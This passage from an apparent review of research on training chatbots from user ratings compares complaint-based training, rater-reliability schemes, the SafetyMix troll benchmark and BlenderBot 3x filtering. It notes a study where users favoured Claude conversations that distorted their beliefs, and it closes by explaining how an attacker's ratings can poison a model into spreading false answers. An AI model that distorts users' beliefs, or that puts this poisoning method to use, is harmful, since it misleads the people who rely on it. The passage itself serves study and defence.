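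Ratings have a similar weakness. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations in which Claude risked distorting their beliefs or taking over their decisions.

### Where learning from users helped

Liu and colleagues tested whether complaints could improve two models with 7 billion weights each, Vicuna and Mistral. GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to three sets of 20,000 prompts, and the researchers trained the models to imitate them. One set used random prompts, and another used prompts whose original answers had drawn complaints. For the third, the researchers also gave GPT-4o-mini the original answer and the complaint. For comparison, they ran KTO on the praise and complaints alone, the closest of these methods to training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

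They scored the results on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 longer, harder questions from WildBench. The table gives the scores for training on WildChat, and higher is better.

| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praise and complaints | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
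| New answers, random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers, prompts that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Training on answers written in light of the user's complaint gave the best results on MT-Bench. On WildBench, it did worse than training on answers to random prompts and left Vicuna below its starting score. KTO helped Mistral but not Vicuna, whose WildBench score fell. On the LMSYS data, using complaints again led to lower WildBench scores than using random prompts, and on MT-Bench it helped only Vicuna. Much of the improvement came from imitating a stronger model, which requires no user feedback.

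Liu and colleagues offer an explanation for the split. Complaints often reveal something the user wanted but had not said, and a model that learns to guess at such wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. Guessing would do more harm on WildBench, which consists largely of detailed requests.

Peng and colleagues had more success. They used their reward model to choose better and worse responses from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, then trained Llama on these pairs with DPO. Llama's average score on six tests rose from 58.1% to 62.6%, compared with 60.4% when they used an existing reward model. This worked only when Llama wrote new responses throughout training; with a fixed set, the average was 58.6%, almost no change. The approach also depended on heavy cleaning, which included correcting 572 labels.

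### What users know that models miss

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (September 2026) reply directly to Liu and colleagues in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They argue that complaints are useful and that the automated judges used to score the results fail to detect the improvement.

OpenAI's o3 model answered 500 difficult questions, mostly about mathematics and code. Another model planted an error in each answer in four different ways: it swapped cause and effect, removed a crucial detail, replaced a name, or reversed a logical condition. In one example, a command to delete inactive accounts lost its last few words and would have deleted every account. The model that planted the errors also wrote a user complaint explaining each one.

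Two models then tried to improve the 2,000 faulty answers, with and without seeing the complaint. Google's Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the errors with the complaint and 86.3% without it, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 77.9% and 42.7%. The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 complaints from real conversations. Gemini resolved 89% of these with the complaint and 70% without it, and Qwen resolved 53% and 26%.

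A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared the two versions in cases where only the one written with the complaint had fixed the problem. On the planted errors, it chose the corrected answer 54.6% of the time for Gemini's revisions and 80.9% for Qwen's. On real complaints, it did so only 34% and 54% of the time. Revisions made without feedback tended to polish the style, and the judge often preferred them despite the remaining error.

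This could explain some of the disappointing results in the earlier study, which used GPT-4 as its judge, but the question remains open because Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train any model on the feedback. The test on real complaints also favours the revisions written with them, because revisions were judged on whether they dealt with the complaint, and only one of the two was written by a model that had been shown it. A human annotator's verdicts agreed well with the automated ones on planted errors (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but poorly on real complaints (0.24).

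The title also claims more than the experiment found. Gemini fixed most planted errors without help, and it succeeded with the complaint but failed without it in only 205 of the 2,000 cases. Those complaints explained how to fix the error, which a thumbs-down can't do. In a smaller test, the researchers told the models only that something was wrong. Gemini's success rate rose by 3.4 percentage points and Qwen's by 10.3.

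The complaints about planted errors were honest by design and mostly accurate: annotators checked 64 of the faulty answers and found that 92% were indeed wrong. The study therefore measures how useful honest complaints are, not how common they are. Even among the real complaints, a model classified only 47.9% as containing feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. The rest were personal preferences, such as wanting a pasta recipe to be vegan.

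If users know things that models can't work out for themselves, false feedback is harder to catch. A developer could have a language model check each correction before training on it, but a model that fails to recognize a true correction could also accept a false one. This is most likely on the questions where users' knowledge is most valuable.

### Nobody has measured intent

No public dataset records what share of ratings are attempts to manipulate a model. The BlenderBot 3 data show how often users and crowdworkers disagreed, but the disagreements could be due to carelessness, taste, malice or a crowdworker's mistake. The safety classifier counted offensive messages. WildChat and LMSYS contain praise and complaints, but not the reasons behind them.

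A single tap on an icon cannot show whether a user gave a wrong rating on purpose, but a long run of wrong ratings from the same account is at least grounds for suspicion.

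## How do user-weighting schemes decide whom to trust?

User-weighting schemes compare each user's labels with a substitute for the truth, usually other people's labels or a model's predictions. Developers need a substitute because they rarely know the right answers, which is part of the reason they ask users. Without one, they usually could not tell when a run of ratings was wrong and should count against an account.

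### Comparing raters with one another

The oldest version of this idea comes from medicine. Patient records contain mistakes, and often nobody can find out what the true entry should have been. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates anyway. Their model gives every rater a confusion matrix, which lists the probability of each label for each possible true answer. For someone who judges chatbot answers leniently, it might look like this:

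| True quality of the answer | Rater says "good" | Rater says "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Bad | 0.3 | 0.7 |

At the start, both the matrices and the true answers are unknown. The procedure estimates each from the other, usually beginning with a majority vote:

1. For each item, use the current matrices to work out how probable each true answer is, given the labels that people chose.
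2. Recompute each rater's matrix from these probabilities. If an item is 80% likely to be good and a rater called it bad, it counts as 0.8 of a mistake.
3. Repeat until the numbers stop changing.

The first step uses this formula:

probability that the truth is t ∝ π(t) × C₁(t, k₁) × C₂(t, k₂) × …

Here π(t) is the share of all items whose true answer is t, and C₁(t, k₁) is the probability that the first rater would give their label, k₁, if the true answer were t. The symbol ∝ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

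Suppose half of all answers are good, Anna is right 90% of the time, and Ben and Carl are each right 60% of the time. Anna rates an answer good, and Ben and Carl rate it bad. The product is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.072 for "good" and 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018 for "bad". The probability that the answer is good is 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.018) = 0.8, even though Anna was outvoted. If the matrices show that Carl is right only 10% of the time, his "bad" rating becomes strong evidence that the answer is good.

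This is an expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which looks for the error rates that make the observed labels most probable. Dawid and Skene call it "slow but sure".

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same procedure to prepare data for preference tuning. Raters pick the better of two responses or call a tie, so each matrix has three rows and three columns. A rater's reliability is their probability of giving the correct label, averaged over the three possible correct labels. The researchers drop comparisons that are probably ties and train on the rest with DPO, giving more weight to those on which reliable raters agree.

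They tested the method on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 people. Compared with DPO on equally weighted votes, the method raised the length-adjusted win rate of Meta's Llama 3 8B on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.6% to 38.3%. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the win rate rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B gained 1.1 points on AlpacaEval 2 and lost 1.1 on Arena-Hard.

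It is unclear how much of this gain came from knowing which raters to trust. A second dataset, HelpSteer2, did not identify its raters, so the researchers treated all first-position annotations as one person's work, all second-position annotations as another's, and so on. Llama's length-adjusted win rate rose there too, from 28.8% to 31.8%. Huang and colleagues argue that the positions still capture real differences in how people rate. But their method also discarded 29% of MultiPref comparisons as ties, instead of 12%, and removing disputed comparisons may have helped regardless of who rated them.

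The procedure needs several people to label the same items. If one user calls seven out of ten answers good, perhaps seven were good and the user is accurate, or perhaps all ten were good and the user made three mistakes. Without another person's labels, both explanations fit equally well. In a private chat, normally only one user ever rates a given answer. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) adds that the checks developers use on paid annotators don't work either, because a platform can't choose what its users ask or require them to rate something twice.

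### Comparing users with a model

Ju and colleagues check users' labels against a model's predictions. In their main experiments, each user supplies short messages and labels each one safe or unsafe. The researchers aim to train a classifier to recognise unsafe messages even though some users label messages wrongly.

To check the labels, the researchers split the training data into several parts, called folds. They hold out one fold, train a classifier on the others, and use it to predict the labels in the held-out fold. They repeat this for every fold, so that each message's label can be compared with a prediction from a classifier trained without that message. A classifier trained on all the labels would be a poor check because it may have memorised the false ones.

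The simplest methods handle each label separately. Per-example removal deletes every label that conflicts with the prediction, while per-example flipping reverses those labels and keeps the messages. In both cases, the researchers train a new classifier on the corrected data, use it to correct the validation data (a small set they use to decide when to stop training), and then train the final classifier on all the data.

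Soft bootstrapping, an earlier method that Ju and colleagues included for comparison, skips the folds and never deletes anything. During training, it replaces the user's label with a mixture:

target = β × user's label + (1 − β) × model's current prediction

Suppose β is 0.8, the user marks a message safe (1), and the model thinks it is only 20% likely to be safe. The target is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84. The user's label still dominates, but the model's doubt weakens it slightly. (This β has nothing to do with the β in DPO.)

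These three methods do not depend on who wrote the label. Per-user removal instead calculates how often each user disagrees with the predictions and deletes all labels from users whose share of disagreements is above a threshold θ. With θ at 0.3, someone who disagrees on four out of ten labels loses all ten, including the six that matched. Per-user+example removal also drops everyone above the threshold, then deletes the remaining users' conflicting labels. A user with three conflicts in ten would keep seven labels.

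The last method, soft per-user robust removal (soft PURR), combines the evidence about the label with the user's record before deciding whether to delete the label:

score(x) = a × f(x) + (1 − a) × g(the same user's other examples)

The first term, f(x), is the probability that the classifier gives to the user's label. If y is 1 for "unsafe" and 0 for "safe", and p is the predicted probability that the message is unsafe, then:

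f(x) = y × p + (1 − y) × (1 − p)

The second term, g, is the average of f over all the user's other labels. The number a sets how much the label itself counts compared with the user's record. The researchers tune both a and the threshold below which they delete a label.

Suppose a and the threshold are both 0.5. A user marks a message safe, and the classifier gives it a 45% chance of being unsafe, so f is 0.55. If the user's other labels average 0.90, the score is 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.725 and the researchers keep the label. If the other labels average 0.25, the score is 0.40 and the researchers delete it.

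A good record can also save a label that looks plainly wrong. If the others average 0.90, f can be as low as 0.10 before the score falls below 0.5. This helps an honest user who noticed something the classifier missed, but also a usually honest user who lies once.

The paper contains a small contradiction about a. The section on real conversations states that soft PURR becomes the per-example method when a is 0. According to the formula, this happens when a is 1, because the user's record then has no effect. At 0, only the user's record would count, not the label. The two weights may be swapped in the code or in the description, so anyone who reuses the paper's settings should check which term a multiplies.

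The users in those real conversations, from the BlenderBot 3 website, had not labeled their own messages, so f also changed, becoming an existing safety classifier's score for each message. This version scores users on how politely they write rather than how honestly they rate.

### Estimating reliability during preference tuning

Ju and colleagues clean the data first and train the final model afterwards. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, do both at once, and use the language model in training as the second opinion. For each comparison, they compute the probability w that the rater's label is correct:

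w = p × q / [ p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q) ]

Here q is the rater's estimated reliability, the probability that one of their labels is correct, and p is the model's probability that the chosen response is actually better. With DPO, p comes from the σ term in the loss.

The training loss gives the rater's choice weight w and the opposite choice weight 1 − w. Suppose the model assigns the rater's choice a probability p of 0.3. If the rater's reliability is 0.9, w is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 0.79, so the model learns mostly from the rater's choice. If the reliability is 0.6, w is about 0.39, and the model learns more from the opposite choice. The rater's new reliability is the average w of their labels, though in practice the researchers update it a little after each small batch of data.

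When DPO training starts, p is 0.5 for every comparison, and w is the rater's starting reliability, set at 0.9 for everyone. The estimates separate only as the model develops its own preferences, which it learns from the same raters.

On MultiPref, the method raised Llama 3 8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 36.7% to 41.1%, and Mistral 7B's from 28.8% to 31.8%. The paper's headline gain of 7 points comes from a different dataset, which does not identify its raters. Cao and colleagues treated all of its labels as coming from a single rater, so that gain does not show whether the method can tell good raters from bad ones. In another test, they added errors to the labels of one of two simulated raters, and the method's estimates closely followed the true error rates.

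RE-PO needs only one label per comparison, so it suits private chats better than Dawid and Skene's method. But neither MultiPref's raters, who took part in a data collection project, nor the simulated raters were members of the public trying to corrupt a model.

Cai and Li do start from ordinary users. ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers and asks which is better. They propose taking one answer from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one, so that the developer knows roughly how often a careful user should choose each. Their formula for a user's behaviour is:

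probability of choosing the stronger model = 0.5 + attentiveness × (μ − 0.5)

Attentiveness runs from 0, for someone who clicks at random, to 1. A fully attentive user would choose the stronger model with probability μ. If μ is 0.74, that user should choose it in about 37 of 50 comparisons, and a random clicker in about 25. An EM algorithm estimates how attentiveness varies across all users and then how attentive each one is likely to be.

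To test this, the researchers simulated 400 users who each gave 50 labels, then trained Qwen2.5 7B with DPO on the labels from the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. The table shows the trained model's win rate against the model before DPO.

| How often attentive users choose the stronger model | All users | Most attentive 80%, as estimated | Filtered by true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
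| 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 50% | 59% | 59% | 67% |

In the last row the two models were identical, so the users' choices revealed nothing about their attention and filtering didn't help.

The simulated users were attentive or careless, but never malicious. Attentiveness can't go below 0, so the formula can't represent someone who deliberately chooses the worse answer. The algorithm would probably treat such a person as very careless and drop their labels, which is reasonable, but nobody tested this. Another drawback is that users must regularly receive an answer from a weaker model.

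### What these schemes take for granted

All of these methods need a lasting identifier, even an anonymous one, that links each user's labels. If users can get a new identifier by opening another account, they can escape a bad record.

These schemes also need a fair number of labels from each user. Soft PURR has no g for a user with only one label. Under Cai and Li's scheme, a user who clicks at random has a 19% chance of choosing the stronger model in at least four of five comparisons, and so looking attentive. Huang and colleagues found that most MultiPref raters with very low reliability scores had labelled too few items for a stable estimate. Ju and colleagues gave each simulated user about ten labels. At BlenderBot 3's average of half a rating per conversation, a typical user would need about 20 conversations to supply that many.

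User-weighting schemes depend on past behaviour predicting future behaviour. Ju and colleagues justify scoring users by observing that trolls tend to be repeat offenders. This is plausible for someone who enjoys wrecking a chatbot, but less so for someone who wants to change one specific answer and has no reason to lie about anything else. A single score per user also ignores that reliability can vary by subject. A nurse may give excellent feedback on medical questions and careless feedback on poems. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out the same limitation in preference models that give each rater one fixed reliability.

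Finally, the substitute for the truth has to be right most of the time. Even a fairly good model will make some honest users look unreliable. The reward model trained on BlenderBot 3's user ratings disagreed with crowdworkers about 19% of the time. Suppose a reference model is wrong on 20% of labels at random, and a user who is always right gives ten labels. Per-user removal with a threshold of 0.3 would remove about 12% of such users, because the model would disagree with four or more of their labels.

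If the reference model learns from the same users it judges, it also needs most of their labels to be correct. In Ju and colleagues' main experiments, half the users were trolls, and the standard type of troll reversed 80% of its labels. About 40% of all labels were wrong, so the classifier still had mostly correct ones to learn from.

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, show what happens when this majority disappears. Their method trains a reward model for simulated robots and learns a trust value for each rater at the same time:

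probability that the rater prefers A to B = σ( trust × [ score(A) − score(B) ] )

The model follows a rater whose trust value is positive, ignores one whose value is near zero, and reverses the choices of one whose value is negative. But changing the sign of every score and every trust value leaves the formula's result the same, so the data fit an honest majority exactly as well as a lying majority with an honest minority. Dawid and Skene's method has the same ambiguity if "good" and "bad" are swapped.

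Hosseini and colleagues start with all scores at zero and equal trust in every rater, so the larger side determines the direction. They tested every mix of reliable, random and adversarial raters in a group of ten. The method found the right direction about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered adversarial ones. When adversarial raters were in the majority, it treated them as reliable and reversed the honest raters' choices.

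RE-PO can avoid this if the language model has sound preferences before training begins. But Cao and colleagues warn that a badly misaligned starting model could assign high confidence to wrong labels.

### When an honest user looks like a troll

The schemes measure disagreement, and people disagree for good reasons. Suppose a user belongs to a group often targeted by a certain kind of joke and labels those jokes unsafe. Most people consider them harmless, so the classifier labels them safe. Three of the user's ten labels are about such jokes and have an f of 0.1. The other seven match the classifier and have an f of 0.9.

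With a and the threshold both set to 0.5, soft PURR gives each of the seven ordinary labels a score of about 0.77 and keeps them. It gives each of the labels on the jokes about 0.41 and deletes them. The user's labels therefore stay in the data only where they agree with everyone else's. A part-time troll who falsely reported three harmless jokes would get the same scores.

The loss can do practical harm as well as being unfair. When a user corrects an error that the classifier also makes, f is low because the correction is new to the classifier. In Ju and colleagues' simulations, most of the methods deleted good labels even when there were no trolls.

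Methods that reverse labels can do more harm than those that delete them. If a minority of users consistently dislikes flattery and everyone else enjoys it, a negative trust value for the minority would make their complaints count in favor of more flattery.

Better statistics can't fully separate careless users from honest dissenters. Cai and Li give an example in which one user is fully attentive and honestly prefers the stronger model 60% of the time. Another would always prefer it when paying attention, but has an attentiveness of only 0.2. Both choose the stronger model in 60% of cases, so their clicks are statistically indistinguishable. Their main analysis avoids this by assuming that all attentive users prefer the stronger model at the same rate (μ), which rules out honest dissenters. They suggest grouping similar users or accounting for the prompt's subject when that assumption fails.

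To group users, the developer has to identify the groups, and choices between two answers may not contain enough information for that. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference tuning, cites a proof that no method can identify hidden types of rater from a finite dataset of such choices alone. Identifying them would require people to rank at least three responses.

A scheme can also compare raters with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes scoring raters on whether their answers stay the same when the timing, wording or order changes, then giving inconsistent raters' labels less weight in training the reward model. Someone with a firm minority opinion would score well. But the developer would have to ask the same question more than once, which is hard in a private chat. A troll who reverses every label would also score well.

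## How well do these schemes work against known kinds of troll?

The most direct way to test a user-weighting scheme is to try it on users whose honesty is known. Real trolls don't identify themselves, so Ju and colleagues simulated them. In their benchmark, SafetyMix, a classifier uses a mixture of helpers' and trolls' labels to learn to recognise unsafe messages. They apply a defence to the labels and count the trained classifier's mistakes.

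### Six kinds of troll

The messages come from a pool of 30,000 that Dinan and colleagues had collected from crowdworkers for earlier research on offensive language. About 10% of the pool is unsafe. Half the pool consists of standard messages. Crowdworkers wrote the other half to fool a classifier, so the unsafe messages in that half tend to be subtle.

The users are simulated. In the main experiments, 200 training messages come from about 20 users, half of them helpers and half trolls. The classifier is a small language model with 128 million weights, and the test set contains 1,000 correctly labelled messages.

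Ju and colleagues define six kinds of troll. For types with an error rate, they set it at 80% in their main experiments, though the published code lets other researchers change it. The last column below is a calculation based on the assumption that users who submit both safe and unsafe messages do so in the same proportions as the pool.

| User | Messages submitted | Labels given | Share of labels that are false |
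|---|---|---|---|
| Helper | Standard, safe and unsafe | Correct | 0% |
| Standard troll | Standard, safe and unsafe | Reversed 80% of the time | 80% |
| Master troll | Difficult, safe and unsafe | Reversed 80% of the time | 80% |
| Lazy troll | Standard, safe and unsafe | Random 80% of the time | 40% |
| Safe troll | Standard and difficult, safe and unsafe | Always "safe" | About 10% |
| Unsafe troll | Standard and difficult, safe and unsafe | Always "unsafe" | About 90% |
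| Gaslight troll | Difficult, unsafe only | Always "safe" | 100% |

A safe troll labels about nine messages in ten correctly, because most messages are safe. Even with a perfect reference model, per-user removal with a threshold of 0.3 would catch only about 1% of safe trolls who had given ten labels each. Their few false labels are all on unsafe messages, which are the ones the classifier most needs to learn from.

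### Results for standard trolls

Shuster and colleagues summarise the error rates when all users are helpers and when half are standard trolls. "Perfect removal" deletes everything from the trolls, which is possible only because the researchers know which users are trolls.

| Defence | Error rate, helpers only | Error rate, half trolls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% |
| Soft bootstrapping | 4% | 24% |
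| Per-example flipping | 6% | 23% |
| Per-example removal | 5% | 19% |
| Per-user removal | 6% | 23% |
| Soft PURR | 4% | 15% |
| Per-user+example removal | 5% | 12% |
| Perfect removal | 4% | 8% |

Perfect removal doesn't bring the error rate back to 4%, probably because it leaves only half as many messages to learn from. Compared with no defence, perfect removal lowers the error rate by 23 percentage points, per-user+example removal by 19, and soft PURR by 16.

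The results for these two methods support Ju and colleagues' conclusion that methods which use the user's record work best, but per-user removal on its own did worse than per-example removal, which ignores who gave the label. This may be because trolls who escape per-user removal keep all their labels, most of them false. For a rough calculation, suppose the reference model is right 70% of the time, and per-user removal drops anyone who disagrees with it on more than half of their ten labels. The model would disagree with a helper on 30% of labels and with a standard troll on 62%, so per-user removal would catch about 68% of the trolls and wrongly drop 5% of the helpers. The combined method also checks the remaining labels one at a time, which can remove many of the false labels left by the trolls who escaped.

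The test set contains 900 safe messages and 100 unsafe ones, according to *Learning to love diligent trolls* (Ilagan, 2023), which reuses it. A classifier that called every message safe would therefore be wrong 10% of the time. If the published error rates count all messages equally, the best defence does slightly worse, at 12%.

However, the commands on the project page load positive and negative examples as separate datasets, so the published figures may be averages of the error rates for the two classes. A model that called everything safe would then have a 50% error rate, and 12% would be a respectable result. The ranking of the defences is informative either way, but the size of the benefit depends on which calculation the researchers used.

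### The price when everyone is honest

When all the users were helpers, the defences left the error rate at 4% or raised it to as much as 6%, which means up to 50% more mistakes. A developer who doesn't know how many trolls there are has to weigh this possible increase against the protection the defences offer.

The two columns of the table give a rough estimate of how common trolls must be before filtering lowers the error rate. If error rates rose in a straight line with the share of trolls, per-user removal would help once more than one user in ten was a troll, and per-user+example removal once more than one in 40 was. A classifier can probably tolerate a few false labels better than a straight line implies, so the true thresholds may be higher.

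### Gaslight trolls

Gaslight trolls reversed the benefit. With no defence, the classifier's error rate was 21%. With the user-based defences, it was between 28% and 38%.

The benchmark's design suggests one explanation. Helpers submit only standard messages, so the training data contain no honest labels for subtle unsafe ones. The reference model therefore learns from subtle abuse that gaslight trolls marked safe, and it may agree with the trolls whose labels it checks. Gaslight trolls also supply half of all labels, all of them false, so these methods lack the correct majority they rely on. If 10% of the helpers' messages are unsafe, false labels outnumber correct ones by about ten to one among unsafe messages.

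Ilagan argues more generally that checking users against a model trained on their own labels can fail when trolls are numerous and agree with one another. SafetyMix's gaslight trolls always agree, because they all follow the same rule.

But this can't fully explain the results for per-user removal. In the gaslight experiment, everything it deleted came from trolls (100% precision), and it found 63% of what they had submitted (recall). If helpers and trolls each supplied 100 messages, the share of false labels would have fallen from 50% to about 27%. The trained classifier should have improved, yet its error rate was the highest of all, at 38%.

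This result remains unexplained. The trolls who survived may have been the ones with the most convincing messages, or the problem may lie in the validation data, which also contain trolls' labels. Ilagan, who largely followed the same training settings, used only 24 validation messages. In a set that small, a few false labels could lead the researchers to stop training at a bad point. A filter that succeeds at finding trolls doesn't guarantee a better classifier.

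### What the simulation leaves out

The reference model has only 200 training messages. More data might make it better at spotting false labels, so SafetyMix could understate how well these methods would work on a large product. On the other hand, half of the users in SafetyMix are trolls, which is probably far more than most products would face.

The trolls also behave more simply than people do, since each follows a fixed rule throughout. None builds up a good record before lying, opens a second account or changes tactics after a label is deleted. The benchmark is therefore a fair test of resistance to people who vandalise a chatbot without much thought, but it can't measure resistance to someone who understands the filter.

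SafetyMix involves only one round of training, so it doesn't test what would happen in a product that keeps learning from users. In such a product, a classifier that accepted false labels in one round might serve as the reference model in the next and accept more of them. Successful filtering could instead make each new reference model better.

Finally, every label is either "safe" or "unsafe", and the trained model only classifies messages. A dialogue model writes answers, and users can give feedback on their accuracy, tone and usefulness as well as their safety. A method that recognises mislabelled insults may be much worse at recognising false praise for a plausible answer.

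### When trolls outnumber helpers

Ilagan's study is the closest thing to a replication of SafetyMix. It also trains on 200 messages from the same pool, but it tests a different defence. Ilagan lacked the computing power to run Ju and colleagues' methods for a direct comparison.

The BlenderBot 3 report describes soft PURR differently. Shuster and colleagues add α times the sum of the user's other scores to the label's score, so setting α to 0 does give the per-example method. This may be the source of the contradiction in Ju and colleagues' paper.

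Ilagan's defence comes from automated essay scoring, where several people grade each training essay and a statistical model corrects for strict and lenient graders. In the simulation, five of 50 users label each message. Latent class analysis, a procedure closely related to Dawid and Skene's, then sorts the messages into two clusters. It doesn't use the text of the messages, so it doesn't need a language model.

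Like the method of Hosseini and colleagues, this procedure can't identify which side is right from the labels alone. Ilagan assumes that most messages are safe and labels the larger cluster as safe, instead of following the majority of raters.

Ilagan's method can recover correct labels even when most users are trolls. In one scenario, 90% of users were "diligent" trolls who reversed 95% of their labels, and the rest were helpers who made mistakes 5% of the time. About 86% of all labels were therefore false, and a majority vote among five users would be wrong about 98% of the time. The method was still highly accurate because the trolls lied so consistently that it could reverse their labels.

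Lazy trolls were harder to handle. When 90% of users were trolls who chose 95% of their labels at random, the method was highly inaccurate and sometimes did worse than a majority vote. Random labels contain no consistent pattern to correct, so careless users can reduce the method's accuracy more than malicious ones.

The assumption that most messages are safe is reasonable when trolls control only the labels, as they do in Ilagan's experiments. In SafetyMix, trolls also supply the messages. If gaslight trolls submitted 100 unsafe messages and helpers submitted 100 messages, 10 of them unsafe, then 110 of the 200 would be unsafe. Even if the procedure separated the clusters perfectly, it would call the larger, unsafe cluster safe and get every label wrong. Ilagan suggests that the assumption should hold for ratings of a chatbot's own messages, since a decent chatbot should be safe more than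 half the time.

The method also requires a lot of labelling. Each user had to label about 20 messages, twice as many as in SafetyMix, and several people had to label each message. In a real product, collecting several labels per message would mean showing parts of private conversations to strangers, which Ilagan recognises as a privacy problem. Users who always choose the same label have to be excluded before the analysis can run. That would remove safe trolls, but also honest users who happened to see only safe messages.

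### Real conversations from BlenderBot 3

Ju and colleagues also tested their methods on 527 messages from 81 BlenderBot 3 conversations. Crowdworkers judged whether each message was acceptable, and the researchers compared methods for finding the unacceptable ones. Shuster and colleagues report that user-based methods improved detection, but they call the results initial.

A user's record can help clarify an ambiguous message. "You know what those people are like" could be about anyone, and might be a harmless complaint about people who talk in cinemas. If the same user has just sent several racist messages, it is more likely to be offensive. Conversations in this test supplied six or seven messages on average, so the methods had some context.

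However, these users had not labelled their own messages, so the test shows only that a record of someone's bad messages helps to find other bad messages from the same person. It does not show that the methods can find false ratings. The result is useful to a developer who wants to train a model to imitate its users and needs to leave out the abusive ones. It is much weaker evidence that the methods can protect a model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

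### Filtering ratings for BlenderBot 3x

Shuster and colleagues said they planned to use user-based methods to filter the data for later versions of the chatbot. Xu and colleagues did this in two ways for BlenderBot 3x.

One scheme was a simple rule for training the full-size dialogue model. It used the reward model and an updated safety classifier to label messages as good or bad, then discarded the good examples from users who had also produced unsafe ones. On data from the BlenderBot 3 website, the update raised the classifier's F1 score for unsafe messages from 51 to 98. But the rule still filters users by what they write and doesn't check their ratings.

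The other was a closer test of user weighting, because it used real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The researchers applied per-user removal before training a reward model. They then measured how well the model matched crowdworkers' unanimous judgements and how accurately it separated safe messages from unsafe ones.

| Training data | Accuracy on good and bad messages | Accuracy on safe and unsafe messages |
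|---|---|---|
| User ratings | 80.7% | 79.4% |
| User ratings after per-user removal | 82.0% | 79.7% |
| Crowdworker labels | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| Crowdworker labels and filtered user ratings | 89.2% | 87.6% |
| Crowdworker labels, user ratings and safety datasets | 87.5% | 98.2% |

Per-user removal raised accuracy on good and bad messages by 1.3 percentage points. This small gain could be partly chance. If the test messages came from the 8% of crowdworker labels reserved for testing, there were at most about 1,830 of them. Each accuracy figure would then have a margin of error of nearly two points, although testing both models on the same messages makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

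Even if the gain is real, it doesn't show that the filter stopped any manipulation. Removing careless users, or honest users whose taste differed from the crowdworkers', could have produced the same improvement. For a user with only one rating, per-user removal is the same as per-example removal.

Even after filtering, the reward model trained on user ratings scored 6.8 points lower than the one trained on the 22,928 crowdworker labels. Adding the filtered ratings to the crowdworker labels raised accuracy by 0.4 points but lowered accuracy on safe and unsafe messages by 2.8 points.

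The filter may have contributed little to that extra 0.4. In a separate comparison, adding about 80,000 user ratings, apparently unfiltered, to 19,312 crowdworker labels raised accuracy from 88.8% to 88.9%. With so many good labels available, user ratings added almost nothing to accuracy, whether or not they were filtered.

Xu and colleagues chose the combination that includes safety datasets as their standard reward model. They list its ratings as "organic", but those in the previous combination as "organic denoised", the name for ratings after per-user removal. It is therefore unclear whether the reward model that helped to train BlenderBot 3x used the filtered ratings.

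## Can a few users deliberately change what the model says?

Half the users in Ju and colleagues' simulations were trolls, and they followed fixed rules. An attacker could instead be one person with a specific aim, such as getting a chatbot to tell everyone that the stock market has crashed. If the developer trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, this person can't submit the claim as training text, because the model writes every response that users rate. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested how much an attacker can do with only prompts and ratings.

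### An attacker with an ordinary account

Like any other user, the attacker in this study can write prompts and rate the responses, but can't see the training data, change the weights or edit what the model wrote. The attack works if the next version of the model gives the attacker's false answer when other people ask an ordinary question.

Hillel and colleagues list several reasons this kind of training has seemed safe. Honest ratings should outnumber false ones. Earlier research suggested that preference tuning changes a model's tone and style more than its factual knowledge. Users can only approve of things the model already says, so a lie that takes an odd prompt to produce should still appear only in response to that prompt.

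A chatbot usually picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The attacker exploits this by writing prompts that sometimes produce a true answer and sometimes a false one, then rewarding the false one.

### How a rating affects other people's questions

One of the false claims in the study was that a "wag" is an animal from the African jungle. When training makes the model more likely to say this after the attacker's prompt, it changes weights that the model also uses to answer someone who asks what a wag is. The more the attacker's prompt resembles that question, the more the change should carry over.

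The attack works best if the model is about equally likely to give either answer, and a simplified calculation shows why. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and p is the probability of the false one. A thumbs-up for the false answer raises its score relative to the true answer by an amount proportional to 1 − p. If p is 0.99, there is almost nothing left to learn. If p is 0.01, each thumbs-up has a strong effect, but the attacker would have to try about 100 times to see the false answer once. The average effect of one attempt is proportional to:

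p × (1 − p)

This is 0.25 when p is 0.5, and about 0.01 when p is 0.01 or 0.99.

Hillel and colleagues give a slightly different reason, which is that the attack selects prompts for which r, the log-ratio in the KTO loss, is near zero. But r starts at zero for every response, so this can't explain why some prompts work better than others.

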